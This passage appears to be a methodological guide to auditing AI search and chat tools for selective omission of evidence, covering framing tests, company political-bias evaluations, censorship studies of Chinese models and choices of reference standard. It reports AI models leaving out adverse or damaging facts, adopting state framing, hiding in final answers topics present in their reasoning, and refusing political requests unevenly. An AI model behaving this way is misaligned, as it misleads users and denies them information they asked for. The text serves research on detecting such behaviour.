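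Eight models each answered in about 150 words, citing the trials by number. They included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Llama models and two small models built for medicine. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled each answer "higher", "lower", "the same" or "uncertain", according to what it implied about the outcome with the treatment. Two answers counted as agreeing if they had the same label.

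Yun and colleagues estimated the noise floor by asking the positive version of each question twice. The first row of the table shows the main result, and the next two rows split the same questions by type.

| Technical questions | Positive version asked twice | Positive and negative versions | Regression coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.2% agreed | 72.0% agreed | −0.219 | 0.80 |
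| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | −0.159 | 0.85 |
| Conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | −0.404 | 0.67 |

The regression predicts whether two answers agree from whether their questions had opposed framings. In the main result, opposed framing reduced the odds of agreement by about 20%. The regression coefficient had a standard error of 0.015. This calculation assumes that all the pairs of answers are independent, although each review supplied 16 of them. Even if the standard error were three times as large, the effect would still be clear.

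Answers to opposed questions disagreed 28.0% of the time, but answers to identical questions disagreed 23.8% of the time, so about 85% of the disagreement would probably have occurred without the change in framing. An auditor without this baseline might have attributed all of it to framing.

The remaining 4.2 points could mean that the models reversed their conclusions on a few questions or shifted the odds moderately on many. The true gap could also be larger or smaller, because the baseline used only the positive version. Without neutral paraphrases, the effect of slant cannot be separated from the effect of new words. Gemini's labels add uncertainty too, because it chose the right label 66.7% of the time on a related but harder test, and Yun and colleagues did not systematically check its labels against human judgement. Random labelling errors would reduce agreement in both columns and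 make the gap look smaller than it is.

The wording of the treatment and condition mattered less than Yun and colleagues had expected. With simpler terms, agreement fell from 75.5% to 71.9%, about as much as with technical terms. They suggest this may be because the abstracts stayed the same whatever the wording. On the open web, a patient who writes "womb cancer" and a doctor who writes "uterine carcinosarcoma" might get different pages.

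The most important result for an auditor is that opposed framing led the models to reach different conclusions more often, even though they cited nearly the same trials. The Jaccard similarity between the sets of trials cited in two answers fell by at most 0.04 for any model, with no change for GPT-5.1. An auditor who compared only lists of sources would therefore have missed the effect.

The models had only about five abstracts to choose from, so they had little room to cite different trials. A live search tool has far more. Still, the result shows that a system can lose evidence at the last stage, by linking to a source without reporting its finding. The overlap in the numbers quoted in the answers fell a little further, by up to 0.08. This is consistent with models taking different figures from the same trials, but Yun and colleagues consider the difference negligible and did not check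 which findings the answers left out.

Overlap can also stay the same while the balance of sources changes. Suppose every answer in the invented data set favours the treatment, and a second answer always keeps four of the first one's six sources. The overlap is 4/8, or 0.5, whether the auditor repeats the question or reverses its slant. On a repeat, the two new sources have the same mix as the two they replace, and the total number of citations against the treatment stays at about 300 out of 1,200. If the reversed question replaces two favourable sources with two adverse ones each time, the total rises to 700. An auditor should therefore label the sources in both versions against the same fixed claim, and compare the change in balance between versions with the change in balance between repeats.

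### Many versions of one question

Yun and colleagues measured whether answers agreed with each other, not whether they were right. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers in *Framing QA*. They collected 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics and expanded them into 54,756 questions. In law, for instance, a person describes a dispute with a shop that has closed, and the model must decide whether the problem concerns courts or consumer rights.

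Some versions name the correct answer ("Is this a courts question?") and others name a wrong one. Each yes-or-no question also has a negated form, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" The researchers put the slant in the question itself, in a premise attached to it, or in both. They tested nine open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

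The multiple-choice format allowed neutral questions, and the models answered 55% to 62% of them correctly. Naming the correct answer raised accuracy to between 70% and 90%. Naming a wrong answer lowered it for seven of the nine models.

Kim and colleagues also calculated a strict score, which counts a case as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was between 48.0% and 60.3%, but the strict score ranged from 1.4% to 35.2%. On yes-or-no questions, the strict score was zero for every model.

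The zero partly reflects how strict the test was. Every yes-or-no case had at least 54 versions, and a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each one correctly would get all 54 right only 0.3% of the time. The models tested averaged between 52.4% and 61.0%, where guessing would score 50%. Much of the failure therefore reflects weak models and confusing negatives rather than slant, and newer models may do much better. Each model answered each prompt once, on a setting that always picks the most likely next word. This removes most of the random variation, so the study doesn't measure how much answers vary by chance when people use these systems normally.

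The position of the slant made a large difference for Mistral 7B. It was right 27.5% of the time when a multiple-choice question itself named a wrong answer, and 85.2% of the time when the question was neutral and only an attached premise pointed to the wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were much closer, at 61.0% and 67.4%. An auditor who writes opposed-framing pairs with the slant only in the background to the question could wrongly conclude that a system resists framing.

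### How OpenAI and Anthropic test political balance

Two AI companies use opposed prompts to test how their models discuss politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and two that are emotionally charged in opposite directions. OpenAI uses GPT-5 thinking, one of its own models, to grade every answer for five kinds of bias.

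One of these, asymmetric coverage, is close to selective omission. It means emphasizing one perspective or omitting others on a subject with several legitimate viewpoints, when the user did not ask for only one side. OpenAI lists it among the three most common forms of bias in its models, along with expressing personal opinions and amplifying the user's emotional language.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity did not score zero. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, partly because few conversations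 are about politics.

The evaluation leaves out web search, which OpenAI says involves separate systems for retrieving and selecting sources. It therefore cannot detect evidence omitted during a search. The five versions are also not always the same question in different words. One neutral prompt is about whether young mothers are happy, while the mildly conservative version is about why the media oppose having children young and what women should do. Good answers to these two prompts would differ.

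Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including prompts for persuasive essays, jokes and the research behind a position. A Claude model checks whether the two answers in each pair are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In the first published results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with the standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer app, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the scores.

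Scores have since approached the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without those instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from more equal treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for arguments to persuade the user, tasks that depend little on choosing evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

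The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by software, could not find how many pairs of prompts the 99% figure was based on, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. It ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and two models from other companies. A judging model from outside Anthropic rated the two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. With so few pairs, a score of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%. The site also repeated some prompts and found stronger evidence of unequal treatment by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than by the one Claude model it retested.

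In its main results, each company used one of its own models to grade its others. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The disagreements matter for omission because, according to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one side received noticeably better arguments and evidence, while Claude did not pass them. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so an outside auditor can rerun the test with a different grader.

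A model can score high on even-handedness even if most of its answers leave out opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, but only 46% of its answers acknowledged an opposing view. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 94% and 35%. Two equally one-sided essays count as even-handed, which is reasonable when the user asked for a persuasive essay. Real users seem to want something other than persuasive essays. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that people rarely asked Claude how to vote and more often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. A user who asks such a question doesn't see the matching answer that would balance the one they get.

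### Asking for the missing evidence

In a direct-request test, the auditor asks a neutral question, saves the answer, and then asks the same system for the best evidence against its conclusion. If the system produces a relevant study that the first answer omitted, it could have supplied that study the first time. This rules out the innocent explanations that the search index lacked the page or that the system could not reach it. The test is still a proposal.

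If a study appears only after the auditor asks for criticism, that does not prove the system had already found it when it wrote the first answer. A request for criticism can trigger new searches, and these may find pages that the original searches missed. The auditor should also check that each new source exists, is relevant, and was online before the first answer. A system told to find fault may offer weak objections or invent strong ones.

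The auditor can make a second request, for more evidence in favour of the conclusion. This helps distinguish selective omission from brevity, because an answer that is merely brief will have left out evidence on both sides. The auditor should make the two requests in separate conversations that start with the same neutral question and answer.

In the invented data, 60 answers cited 360 favourable sources and no adverse ones. If each question's candidate pool has 14 favourable sources and six adverse ones, these answers omitted 480 favourable sources and 360 adverse ones. Suppose that the tool, when asked for the omitted sources, supplies 320 of the favourable ones and 240 of the adverse ones. That is two thirds of each, so the tool can reach both kinds equally well. Difficulty in reaching adverse sources therefore cannot easily explain why the original answers cited none.

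Suppose instead that the tool supplies only 36 of the 360 adverse sources, or 10%, but still two thirds of the favourable ones. Then the more likely cause is the index or the search. The index may hold few critical pages, or the search may rank them too low to find. The reader of the original answers is no better off, but the remedy is different.

### Changing the language

An auditor can also translate a question and compare the answers. This could reveal omissions that affect only some users. For example, a tool might describe a medicine's risks in English but not in Spanish. One reason to check is that Wright and colleagues found that models' claims about several countries matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language edition.

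Changing the language of a question also changes several other things. The web holds different evidence in each language, and a search tool may favour pages in the language of the question. The same medicine may have different approved uses in different countries, so some differences between answers are correct. Translation can add a slant, and the system may write or search less well in one language. The people or models that label the sources may also apply different standards to each language.

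The auditor can remove some of these confounds. A second translator can translate the question back into the original language, which helps to catch an accidental slant. Keeping the account's country setting fixed separates the effect of language from that of location. Asking in Spanish for sources in any language shows whether the tool can reach the English evidence. As in the other tests, the auditor needs to ask the question several times in each language.

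Each language also needs its own candidate pool. Suppose that in the invented data 25% of the English citations are adverse, and that a Spanish version of the same audit finds only 15%. If 30% of the relevant English sources are adverse and only 18% of the Spanish ones are, the tool cites adverse evidence at five sixths of its available share in both languages. Spanish readers see less of it because a smaller share of the relevant Spanish sources is adverse. An auditor who thinks a search tool should translate evidence for its users would merge the two pools and judge the Spanish answers more harshly.

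### Why consistency is not enough

The main objection to judging a system by its consistency is that a system can pass while omitting the same evidence every time. A tool that never cites adverse evidence will give the same slanted answer to every paraphrase and to both questions in an opposed-framing pair. A tool may also fail because it responds to what each user asked, even when the questions call for different evidence, as the leading questions in DeepTRACE do.

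Some of Yun and colleagues' templates are open to this objection. "Are there scientific studies showing X is good for Y?" and "Are there scientific studies showing X is harmful for Y?" have the same form, but both kinds of study can exist for the same treatment. Demanding equal treatment can also penalize accuracy. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that models that focus on facts can appear politically biased when the facts on a contested issue favor one side.

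To meet this objection, the auditor can still rephrase the question, but must compare the answers with outside evidence as well as with each other. Three hypothetical tools show why both comparisons are necessary. In this example, 30% of the sources in the candidate pool count against the treatment.

| Invented tool | Citations against the treatment when asked "Does it work?" | When asked "Does it not work?" | Passes a consistency test? | Matches the pool? |
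|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | Yes | No |
| B | 10% | 50% | No | Only on average |
| C | 30% | 30% | Yes | Yes |

Tools A and C would pass a consistency test. Tools B and C would pass if the auditor combined the answers to both questions and compared the total with the pool. The auditor will find fault with both A and B only by comparing the answers to each version separately with the pool.

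The next test for Tool A is to ask directly for the evidence it leaves out, to see whether it can produce it. For Tool B, the next test is a neutral question. If 30% of its citations then count against the treatment, the tool selects evidence fairly until a user leans one way, and the concern is how strongly it follows that leaning. If the figure is still 10%, the tool favours the treatment by default, and users see the opposing evidence only when they already suspect it exists.

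## Choosing the standard of comparison

Every test described so far needs a reference distribution, the mix of evidence expected from an even-handed answer. Nobody can observe that mix directly, so the auditor has to choose a proxy for it, and the result of the test can depend on which proxy they choose.

In the invented data set, 300 of the 1,200 citations, or 25%, are adverse. Suppose the auditor could compare that share with an even split, with the 30% adverse share in a search pool, or with the 20% adverse share from a systematic review that gives better studies more weight.

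| Standard (invented data) | Expected adverse citations | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, 50% adverse | 600 | 300 | 300 too few |
| Search pool, 30% adverse | 360 | 300 | 60 too few |
| Quality-weighted review, 20% adverse | 240 | 300 | 60 too many |

If the citations are independent, each difference is more than 3.5 standard deviations, so chance is a poor explanation for any of them. A larger sample would make the auditor more confident in the conclusion drawn from the chosen standard, but it would not show whether that standard is the right one.

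### Even balance

An even split is the easiest standard to set because it requires no research. An auditor who uses it assumes either that the evidence on a question is equally divided or that both sides deserve equal space regardless of the evidence.

On settled questions, this standard rewards false balance, which means presenting a fringe position and a well-supported one as equals. Suppose 98 of the 100 relevant studies find that a vaccine does not cause a certain disease, and two find that it does. An answer that cites two studies on each side matches the even split. But it cites every dissenting study and only about 2% of the others, so it selects evidence by side far more strongly than the tool in the invented data does.

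A departure from an even split is hard to interpret, as research on television news shows. *Is Network News Coverage of the President Biased?* (Groeling and Kernell, 1998) discusses a project that scored every sentence of the three main American networks' evening news stories about the president. Coverage of George Bush and Bill Clinton was more favourable than unfavourable in only three of the 24 quarters studied. Journalists may have been hostile, or there may have been more bad news than good to report.

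Counting every statement equally adds to the problem. In early 1991, after the Gulf War, 88% of Americans approved of Bush's performance, but news coverage of him was barely favourable on balance. Outside sources on ABC supported his war policy 26% of the time and Iraq's policies 21% of the time, partly because foreign nationals' statements counted as much as anyone else's.

Comparing two people with each other instead of with an even split doesn't remove the difficulty. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes a 2008 count in which 72% of television news statements about Barack Obama were negative, against 57% for John McCain. Many people believed that journalists were softer on Obama. The count cannot show whether they were right, because it does not include the good and bad news about each candidate that the networks left out.

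Even balance is most defensible for questions that evidence cannot decide, such as whether voting should be compulsory. For these questions, the auditor applies it to the arguments on each side, but still needs another standard for factual claims, such as those about the effect of compulsory voting on turnout.

### Search results and the published record

A search pool can be built for almost any question, but it is a fair standard only if the searches do not favour a side. Ranking can push critical pages down. Companies that sell a treatment have a commercial reason to publish favourable pages about it, and those pages enter the pool alongside independent ones. If the audited system relies on the same index as the auditor's search, both will lack the same pages, and the comparison will not reveal that they are missing.

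A search of published research also inherits publication bias. In the 105 antidepressant trials that de Vries and colleagues assembled, for example, the adverse share depends heavily on which record the auditor uses.

| Record of the antidepressant trials | Adverse trials | Adverse share |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, as the FDA judged them | 52 of 105 | 50% |
| Trials published in journals, as the FDA judged them | 25 of 77 | 32% |
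| The same published trials, by the main result in each article | 15 of 77 | 19% |
| The same published trials, counting only articles that stated unambiguously that the drug had not beaten placebo | 4 of 77 | 5% |

If 25% of an AI tool's citations were adverse, that share would be well below the FDA's record but above what a reader of the articles would find. An auditor who judges the tool against the FDA's figure partly blames it for the behaviour of researchers and journals, but one who uses the articles' own conclusions excuses any distortion the tool passes on from them. An auditor who reports both comparisons can show how much of the imbalance existed before the tool began its search.

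### Systematic reviews and official records

An auditor who uses a systematic review as the standard does not have to judge relevance and quality, but must assume that the reviewers searched thoroughly and that their rules for including studies did not favour a side. Few questions have a suitable review, and a review contains nothing published after its search ended. AI tools may also cite recent studies disproportionately, as the comparison of chatbots with Cochrane reviews suggested. If the newest trials of a drug are disappointing, a tool that cites them will appear to overstate the case against the drug. The auditor can avoid this error by testing only the cited studies published before the search ended and reporting the newer ones separately.

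The auditor also has to apply the same quality rule to both sides of the comparison. The opening example shows a surplus of adverse citations because it compares an unweighted list of citations with a quality-weighted standard. Suppose that 600 of the example's 1,200 citations are to studies good enough for the review, and that 90 of these are adverse. That is 15%, below the review's 20%. Of the other 600 citations, 210 are adverse, or 35%. The tool then cites many adverse studies, but most are weak ones that a reader can easily dismiss, and too few are strong.

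Official records meant to be complete, such as the FDA's list of trials, avoid most problems of search and publication. They exist only where a law or institution requires people to register everything, and they can still have gaps if some activity goes unregistered.

### The unobserved population in news research

Researchers who study how editors choose stories have long faced the same problem as the auditor. They can see every story a network broadcasts but not the ones it rejected, which Scientific American calls the "unobserved population".

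Groeling and Kernell studied news coverage of presidential approval polls, for which every potential story is on record. ABC, CBS and NBC ran their own polls and archived the results, including those that never reached the evening news. A rise in approval is good news for the president and a fall is bad news, so the researchers did not need judges to classify the results.

| Network, 1990 to 1995 | Approval polls taken | Polls broadcast | Share broadcast |
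|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | 106 | 32 | 30% |
| NBC | 64 | 43 | 67% |
| ABC | 71 | 20 | 28% |

Groeling and Kernell tested three explanations for which polls were broadcast. If the result had no influence on editors, the chance of a broadcast would be the same whatever the poll found. If editors wanted newsworthy results, large rises and large falls would both be more likely to appear than small changes. If they were biased against presidents, falls would be more likely to appear than rises of the same size. The data gave qualified support to the bias explanation and stronger support to newsworthiness. *News as selection bias* describes the same preference for polls that show larger changes, even when the changes are within the margin of error.

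The networks' archives could have been skewed too, because a network might conduct more polls when it expected bad news. Groeling and Kernell therefore separately examined the decision to conduct a poll, using Gallup's approval ratings to estimate what each network could have expected to find. NBC was slightly more likely to conduct a poll when approval was falling, while CBS responded to changes in both directions. The signs of bias were stronger in decisions about what to broadcast. An auditor who relies on an official record should similarly ask who decided what went into it.

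In a later study, described in Scientific American, Groeling added Fox News and compared coverage of presidents from different parties between 1997 and 2008. A general preference for bad news would lead a network to favor reports of falls in approval over rises, whichever party the president belonged to. CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point fall than a similar rise for Clinton, a Democrat, but 33% more likely to report the fall for George W. Bush, a Republican. Fox showed the opposite pattern, as it was 67% less likely to report a rise than a fall for Clinton and 36% more likely to report a rise than a fall for Bush. The statistical significance of the results varied between networks.

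An equivalent AI audit is still a proposal. The auditor would choose subjects for which a complete list of the evidence exists, such as every national poll in an election campaign or every trial in a registry that requires results to be reported. They would ask the tool about each subject many times and check which items on the list it cited. To copy Groeling's comparison of two presidents, the auditor should include some subjects where the adverse evidence is dull and others where it is striking. For example, the unfavourable trials of one drug may find only that it did no better than placebo, while those of another may report alarming side effects. A tool biased towards striking findings would cite too little of the adverse evidence about the first drug only, whereas a tool biased towards treatments would do so for both.

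Where no complete list exists, news researchers have used substitutes. *Fair and Balanced?*, a study of media bias, mentions that Baum and Groeling tracked which Reuters and Associated Press stories other outlets published. The agencies' output served as the population, much as a search pool does for AI answers. Groseclose and Milyo compared the think tanks that news outlets cited with those that members of Congress cited, and placed most major outlets to the left of the average legislator. But legislators choose their sources for political reasons, so an outlet to the left of Congress may still reflect the balance of the evidence.

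Different designs have also led to different conclusions. The Batten School's *Batten’s John Holbein suggests claims of ideological bias among the media* describes research that combined a survey of political journalists with an analysis of newspaper content. The research found no evidence of gatekeeping (bias in what journalists choose to cover) and only small shifts in tone.

### Expert-written answers

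An auditor can pay experts to answer the same questions as the AI and use the mix of evidence in their answers as the standard. This suits questions where a good answer depends on judgement about which studies matter. It assumes that the experts don't favour one side when they choose evidence, which is doubtful, because the studies of citations in research on bisphenol A and stroke drugs found that scientists cite some results much more often than others. Experts who know a literature mainly through its most cited papers may repeat its biases.

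Experts' time is expensive, so the method is limited to small samples. If three experts each spent three hours on every question in the invented data, the 200 questions would take 1,800 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Using only one expert would hide any disagreement among experts. Suppose 18%, 27% and 36% of the citations in three experts' answers are adverse. The tool's 25% falls within that range, so the auditor could not say that it departs from expert practice. A comparison with only the third expert, however, would suggest a large omission.

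### Other AI models

Other AI models provide an inexpensive standard that covers any subject. The auditor asks several models the same question and expects an answer to include any evidence that most of them mention. This works only if the models do not all leave out the same things. Audits of political suppression in Chinese models help test that assumption, because China's censorship rules suggest where to expect omissions.

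Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from about 10% to 60%, while no American model refused more than 2.8% of them. The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology could not fully explain the larger gap on political questions. Switching the questions to English made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one.

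Some models did not refuse to answer but left out the central facts. Asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully, and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. The American models were a useful standard because they answered nearly every question. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the difference.

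American models are a less reliable standard for other requests. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from American and Chinese companies for flyers and poems criticizing leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech but 14% of those about freer countries. The Board could not determine the cause, and its requests were for political material, not evidence.

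How restricted a model appears depends on which models it is compared with. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, an article in Fortune, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, China's leader. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material about any country. A Chinese model that refused every flyer about Xi would look normal beside Claude Sonnet 4 and heavily restricted beside Gemini 3 Flash. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, studied a different set of ten models and also found that the overall gap in political refusals between Chinese and American models depended on which models they included.

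Counting refusals can also make a slanted model look open. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a human review of 128 answers that four models gave to politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen answered every question, but 94% of its answers used the Chinese Communist Party's framing. Small comparisons can mislead too. In the same study, an initial screen of eight items suggested that discrimination against these topics was widespread, including in models from non-Chinese companies, but the fuller results showed it mainly in Chinese models.

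Models from rival companies can omit the same information because they were trained on the same pages. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examined the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, to media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

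To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 6,400 of these documents. When prompted in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Consistent with this, human annotators rated commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions as more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons. An auditor who used one of these models as the standard for another might therefore find no difference between them, even though both had absorbed the same slant.

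Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used agreement among models as the standard for identifying omissions. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures, and used another model to record the crimes, human rights and development goals that each description associated with the person. If at least 80% of the usable descriptions of a person mentioned a point, its absence from any other description of that person counted as an omission. For example, GPT-4o left out at least one crime that met this threshold for 9% of 310 figures from a group of developed countries.

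The 80% rule can miss an omission shared by all the Chinese models, which is the kind of omission an audit of those models should detect. Three of the 14 models came from Chinese companies. Suppose that all 14 gave a usable description of a Chinese leader and only the three Chinese models left out a particular crime. Eleven of the 14, or 79%, would mention it. That is below the threshold, so the crime would not count as something an answer should contain, and the audit would not record an omission for any of the Chinese models. This may help explain why a crime met the threshold for only nine of the 57 figures born in China.

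Lowering the threshold would catch such cases but also count more ordinary disagreements as omissions. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent record of what a description should contain, and that a mostly Western panel may exaggerate omission by other models. They also did not control for length, and the models with the highest omission rates tended to give shorter answers. A panel of models is therefore better suited to suggesting what an answer might be missing than to proving that the answer should have included it.

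### The same system under neutral conditions

An auditor can compare a system with itself under two conditions, as directional tests and opposed-framing pairs do, which avoids having to choose other models. This comparison cannot reveal evidence that the system omits under both conditions.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, as a standard for its final answers, since the developer interface returned both. They asked the model about 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had censored. For 72 topics, or about 11%, the topic's words appeared in the reasoning but not at all in the answer. None of 20 comparison topics unrelated to China showed this pattern.

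Twenty topics are too few to show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 11% for these as well, all 20 would still pass about one time in ten. An answer can also name a topic but leave out the damaging facts about it, so the measure catches only the most obvious omissions. And if the reasoning leaves out a fact too, comparing it with the answer will not reveal the omission.

Researchers who study police stops have developed a more careful way to compare a decision-maker with itself. In Oakland, California, black people made up 35% of residents but 56% of the people police stopped in the second half of 2003 (Ridgeway, 2004). The resident population is a poor benchmark because residents differ in how much, where, and how they drive. Grogger and Ridgeway (2005), in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops*, call the choice of benchmark the key problem in testing for racial profiling.

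The "veil of darkness" test relies on the fact that officers can see a driver's race less easily at night. If race influences whom they stop, black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than in darkness. Different people drive at different hours, so the test compares stops made at the same clock time, such as 6:30 in the evening, when it is light in some months and dark in others.

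*Assessing Racial Profiling More Credibly* (Ridgeway and Riley, 2004) applied the idea to the Oakland stops. Black drivers made up 50% of those stopped in the hour before sunset and 54% in the hour after it. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from what profiling would produce. The census comparison had suggested that the police stopped far too many black drivers, while the comparison with darkness gave little evidence that officers chose drivers by race. Both results can be right. If the police patrolled black neighbourhoods more heavily at all hours, black drivers would face more stops both in daylight and in darkness, and the test would not detect the effect of the heavier patrolling.

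The veil-of-darkness test can also fail if drivers change their behaviour. Kalinowski, Ross and Ross (2019), in *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Tests of Racial Profiling in Police Traffic Stops*, found signs that black motorists drive more carefully in daylight, when the police can see them. In Massachusetts, black drivers stopped for speeding were going about 5% slower in daylight than in darkness. More careful driving leads to fewer daylight stops, which can cancel the effect of discrimination on the test. In eastern Tennessee, the test gave 1.00, which analysts normally read as no discrimination. Kalinowski and colleagues estimated that it would have been 1.22 if drivers had not adjusted. In Massachusetts, the same correction raised the result from 1.38 to 2.74.

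Liu and colleagues ran the closest AI equivalent of this test. They changed only whether a political request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. This result is more reliable than the overall gap between Chinese and American models, because it does not depend on which American models the researchers chose. The Chinese models also refused requests to help people organize more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organizing was peaceful and supported the government. An auditor who labelled requests only as for or against the government would have missed that pattern.

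An auditor could test for selective omission by hiding names instead of changing them. They would give the system the same trial reports on a drug twice, once with the drug's and manufacturer's names and once with codes such as "Drug A", and ask for a short summary each time. Suppose 25% of the findings in the summaries are adverse when the names are visible and 32% when they are hidden. The evidence is the same in both versions, so the names probably caused the difference.

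This audit is a proposal, and it has weaknesses like those of the police test. The system may recognize a famous trial from its size and dates, just as street lighting can reveal a driver at night. Hiding the names may also keep the system from using information that should affect the answer, such as a journal's later retraction of one of the trials. Above all, the auditor has to supply the documents, because nobody can search the web for a drug without naming it. The test therefore covers only how a system uses the evidence it is given, not what its search leaves out.

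### Matching the standard to the question

No standard suits every question, so the auditor should choose a main standard whose assumptions are reasonable for the question being audited, and a second one that would fail for different reasons.

| Kind of question | Main standard | Second standard |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment with a recent systematic review | The studies in the review | The official trial record |
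| A subject with compulsory registration | The complete official record | Published sources only |
| A factual question with no review or registry | A pool from several search tools | Expert answers to a sample of the questions |
| A settled scientific question | A systematic review or several expert answers | A search pool restricted to research |
| A question of values | An even balance of arguments | The same system's answer to a differently worded question |
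| Suspected favouritism towards a company or government | The same system with the name changed or hidden | A search pool |

Other AI models do not appear in the table because their shared gaps make them a poor basis for a verdict. They are still useful for finding facts that the auditor's own search missed, especially if the models come from several countries.

Two standards with different weaknesses can support a conclusion that neither could support alone. If a tool falls short of both a search pool and a systematic review, poor ranking by a search engine is an unlikely explanation, because the reviewers did not rely on that ranking. Adding more standards does not always help. Comparing the tool with an even split on a settled question would only create a false alarm, and a second search engine adds little if it favours the same popular websites as the first.

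When standards differ, comparing a tool's evidence with each can show where an imbalance arises. A tool that matches the published trials of a drug but not the FDA's record is passing on publication bias. If it matches neither, the tool or its search may be adding a bias of its own.

The auditor should name the main standard before collecting any answers. Otherwise, in the invented data, someone could choose the even split to accuse the tool or the review to defend it.

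The auditor should also report which standards would change the verdict. With 1,200 independent citations, the margin of error around the tool's 25% is about 2.5 percentage points. The tool cites too little adverse evidence by any standard that puts the adverse share above about 27.5%, and too much by any standard that puts it below about 22.5%. A reader who believes that a third of the evidence is adverse can see that the tool cites too little of it, even if the auditor chose a different standard.

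## Confirming a suspected omission with logs, replays and planted documents

A statistical test can reveal a gap. In the invented data, for example, 60 adverse citations are missing when the auditor compares the data with a search pool. An auditor might draw three conclusions from such a gap, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest conclusion is that the gap exists, meaning that the answers contain less adverse evidence than the chosen standard predicts, by more than chance would explain. Counting citations can establish this. A stronger conclusion is that selection by side caused the gap, meaning that the missing documents would have been more likely to appear if they had supported the other side but were otherwise identical. To test this directly, the auditor has to change a document's side and leave everything else alone. The strongest conclusion is that someone intended the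 omission. Evidence of intent is found in company emails, written instructions to the model and testimony, which a court or regulator might obtain but an outside auditor rarely can.

When journals block crawlers, the evidence can have a real gap that does not come from favouring one side, because favourable studies in those journals would have been missing too.

### Innocent causes to rule out

An innocent cause is a feature of a document, other than the side it supports, that makes it less likely to reach the answer. It creates a gap only if adverse documents have that feature more often than favourable ones, so the auditor can start by counting how many documents in each group have it.

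| Innocent cause | How it could reduce adverse evidence | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | Critical studies sit on obscure pages that the search misses | Ask the tool for the study by its exact title |
| Document position | Critical pages rank lower in the results | Compare pages of the same rank, or swap their positions in a replay |
| Format | Critical findings appear in dense reports, favourable ones on tidy web pages | Give both the same layout in a replay |
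| Length limits | Caveats come late in a document, after the system has cut it off | Move the finding to the first paragraph, or ask for a longer answer |
| Paywalls and crawler blocking | Journals with critical studies shut out the system | Repeat the test without the pages it cannot open |
| Language | Critical studies are in a language the tool rarely searches | Ask in that language |
| Source quality | Critical studies are smaller or weaker | Have judges rate quality without seeing the results, then compare studies with equal ratings |

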